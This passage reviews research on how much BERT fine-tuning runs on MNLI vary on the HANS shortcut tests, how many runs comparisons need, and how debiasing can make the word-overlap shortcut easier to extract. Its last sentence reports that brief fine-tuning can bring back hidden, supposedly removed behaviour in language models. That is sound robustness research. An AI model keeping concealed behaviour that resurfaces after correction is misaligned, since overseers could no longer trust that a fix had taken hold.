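All these comparisons assume that the difference between two models is larger than the difference between two runs of one model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested how much runs can differ by fine-tuning BERT on MNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights. They changed only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final classification layer.

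| Test | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% | under 0.5 points |
| HANS, lexical overlap, entailed | 93% | 98% | 96% | 1 point |
| HANS, lexical overlap, not entailed | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 points |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66.2% | 19% | 17 points |
| Passives, not entailed | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |

On MNLI, any two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. But when the two sentences in a pair had subject and object swapped, some runs were always wrong, while one was right about two thirds of the time. Every run scored at least 93% on the entailed pairs with lexical overlap, so the better runs were not just answering "not entailed" more often. A researcher who happened to get a run that scored 0% on the swapped pairs might have concluded that BERT could not learn the distinction from MNLI.

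Results on five of the six main parts of HANS were fairly consistent across runs, and all 100 runs failed on passives. This is much better evidence of a real obstacle than a single failed run would be, though it applies only to that training set and those settings.

Many of the experiments with contrary examples used three runs. With a standard deviation of 17 points, the standard error is about 10 points for an average of three runs and about 14 for the difference between two such averages. Two groups that differ only by chance would end up 20 or more points apart about one time in seven. Reducing the 95% margin of error on the difference to 10 points would take about 23 runs per group. These figures assume a normal distribution, which holds only roughly here, and other tasks may vary less. Min and colleagues' 15 runs per dose were plenty for their main result, though. Even their smallest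 dose raised accuracy on swapped sentences by about seven standard errors, if the spread stayed the same.

At very low doses, such as Lovering and colleagues' two sentences, results also depend on which examples are chosen by chance. Liu and colleagues used nested samples, which make neighbouring points on a curve easier to compare but make every point depend on the same first draw. It would be better to draw several sets of ten examples, enlarge each one separately, and repeat the training from several random starts.

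An average can also hide a split between two groups of runs. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work on the same 100 models found that those that did well on lexical overlap and those that did badly lie in separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights. If a dose moves some runs from one region to the other, the average will rise smoothly even though no single run changed gradually. Plotting every run would show this.

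The number of runs needed depends on the model too. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger, or an estimated 0.21 and 2.08 after allowing for luck with the particular test questions. A bigger test would therefore remove most of the smaller model's variation but little of the larger model's, because the larger model's runs differed in quality.

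### When the answers change but the shortcut remains detectable

Even when contrary training changes a model's answers consistently across runs, the model may not have lost the shortcut feature. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) often found that the feature became more accessible instead. They studied methods that change how much each training example counts, without adding new examples. In one method, a weak model first learns the shortcut. If it gives the correct label a probability *p*, the main model's loss on that example is multiplied by (1 − *p*)^γ. With γ = 2, an example has a weight of 0.01 if the weak model gives the correct label a probability of 90%, and 0.49 if it gives it 30%. The contrary examples already in the data therefore count for much more relative to the others.

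They then trained linear probes to detect whether every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. Compression is the number of bits the labels would take without any learning, divided by their description length, so higher compression means the feature is easier to extract.

| BERT model | Compression | Accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | not tested |
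| Pretrained only | 1.9 | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on MNLI | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Fine-tuned with the weighted loss | 4.8 | 75.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made word overlap easier to extract. The weighted loss made it easier still and nearly doubled accuracy on the pairs that expose the shortcut. Raising γ from 1 to 4 increased the effect. Mendelson and Belinkov compared several methods on three datasets, and in six of seven comparisons, the shortcut tended to be easier to extract from the models that improved more. Each comparison covered only six to eight models, so the weaker correlations mean little. On SNLI, however, two of the seven methods improved accuracy on HANS while making overlap harder to extract.

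A model may need to detect overlap to correct for it. For instance, it could learn to require stronger evidence of entailment when the two sentences share all their words. It would then give better answers than a model that treats overlap as proof, but would need to detect overlap at least as much. The later layers could also have stopped relying on the overlap feature while the earlier ones still compute it. Mendelson and Belinkov did not test these explanations, and they note that a more extractable shortcut isn't necessarily harmful.

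Adding contrary examples may not have the same effect on representations, but a researcher could check by running the probe before and after each batch is added. The researcher could also train the corrected model further on ambiguous data to see how quickly the shortcut returns. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* cites a finding that a few steps of fine-tuning brought back unwanted behaviour after the use of methods meant to make models forget it.
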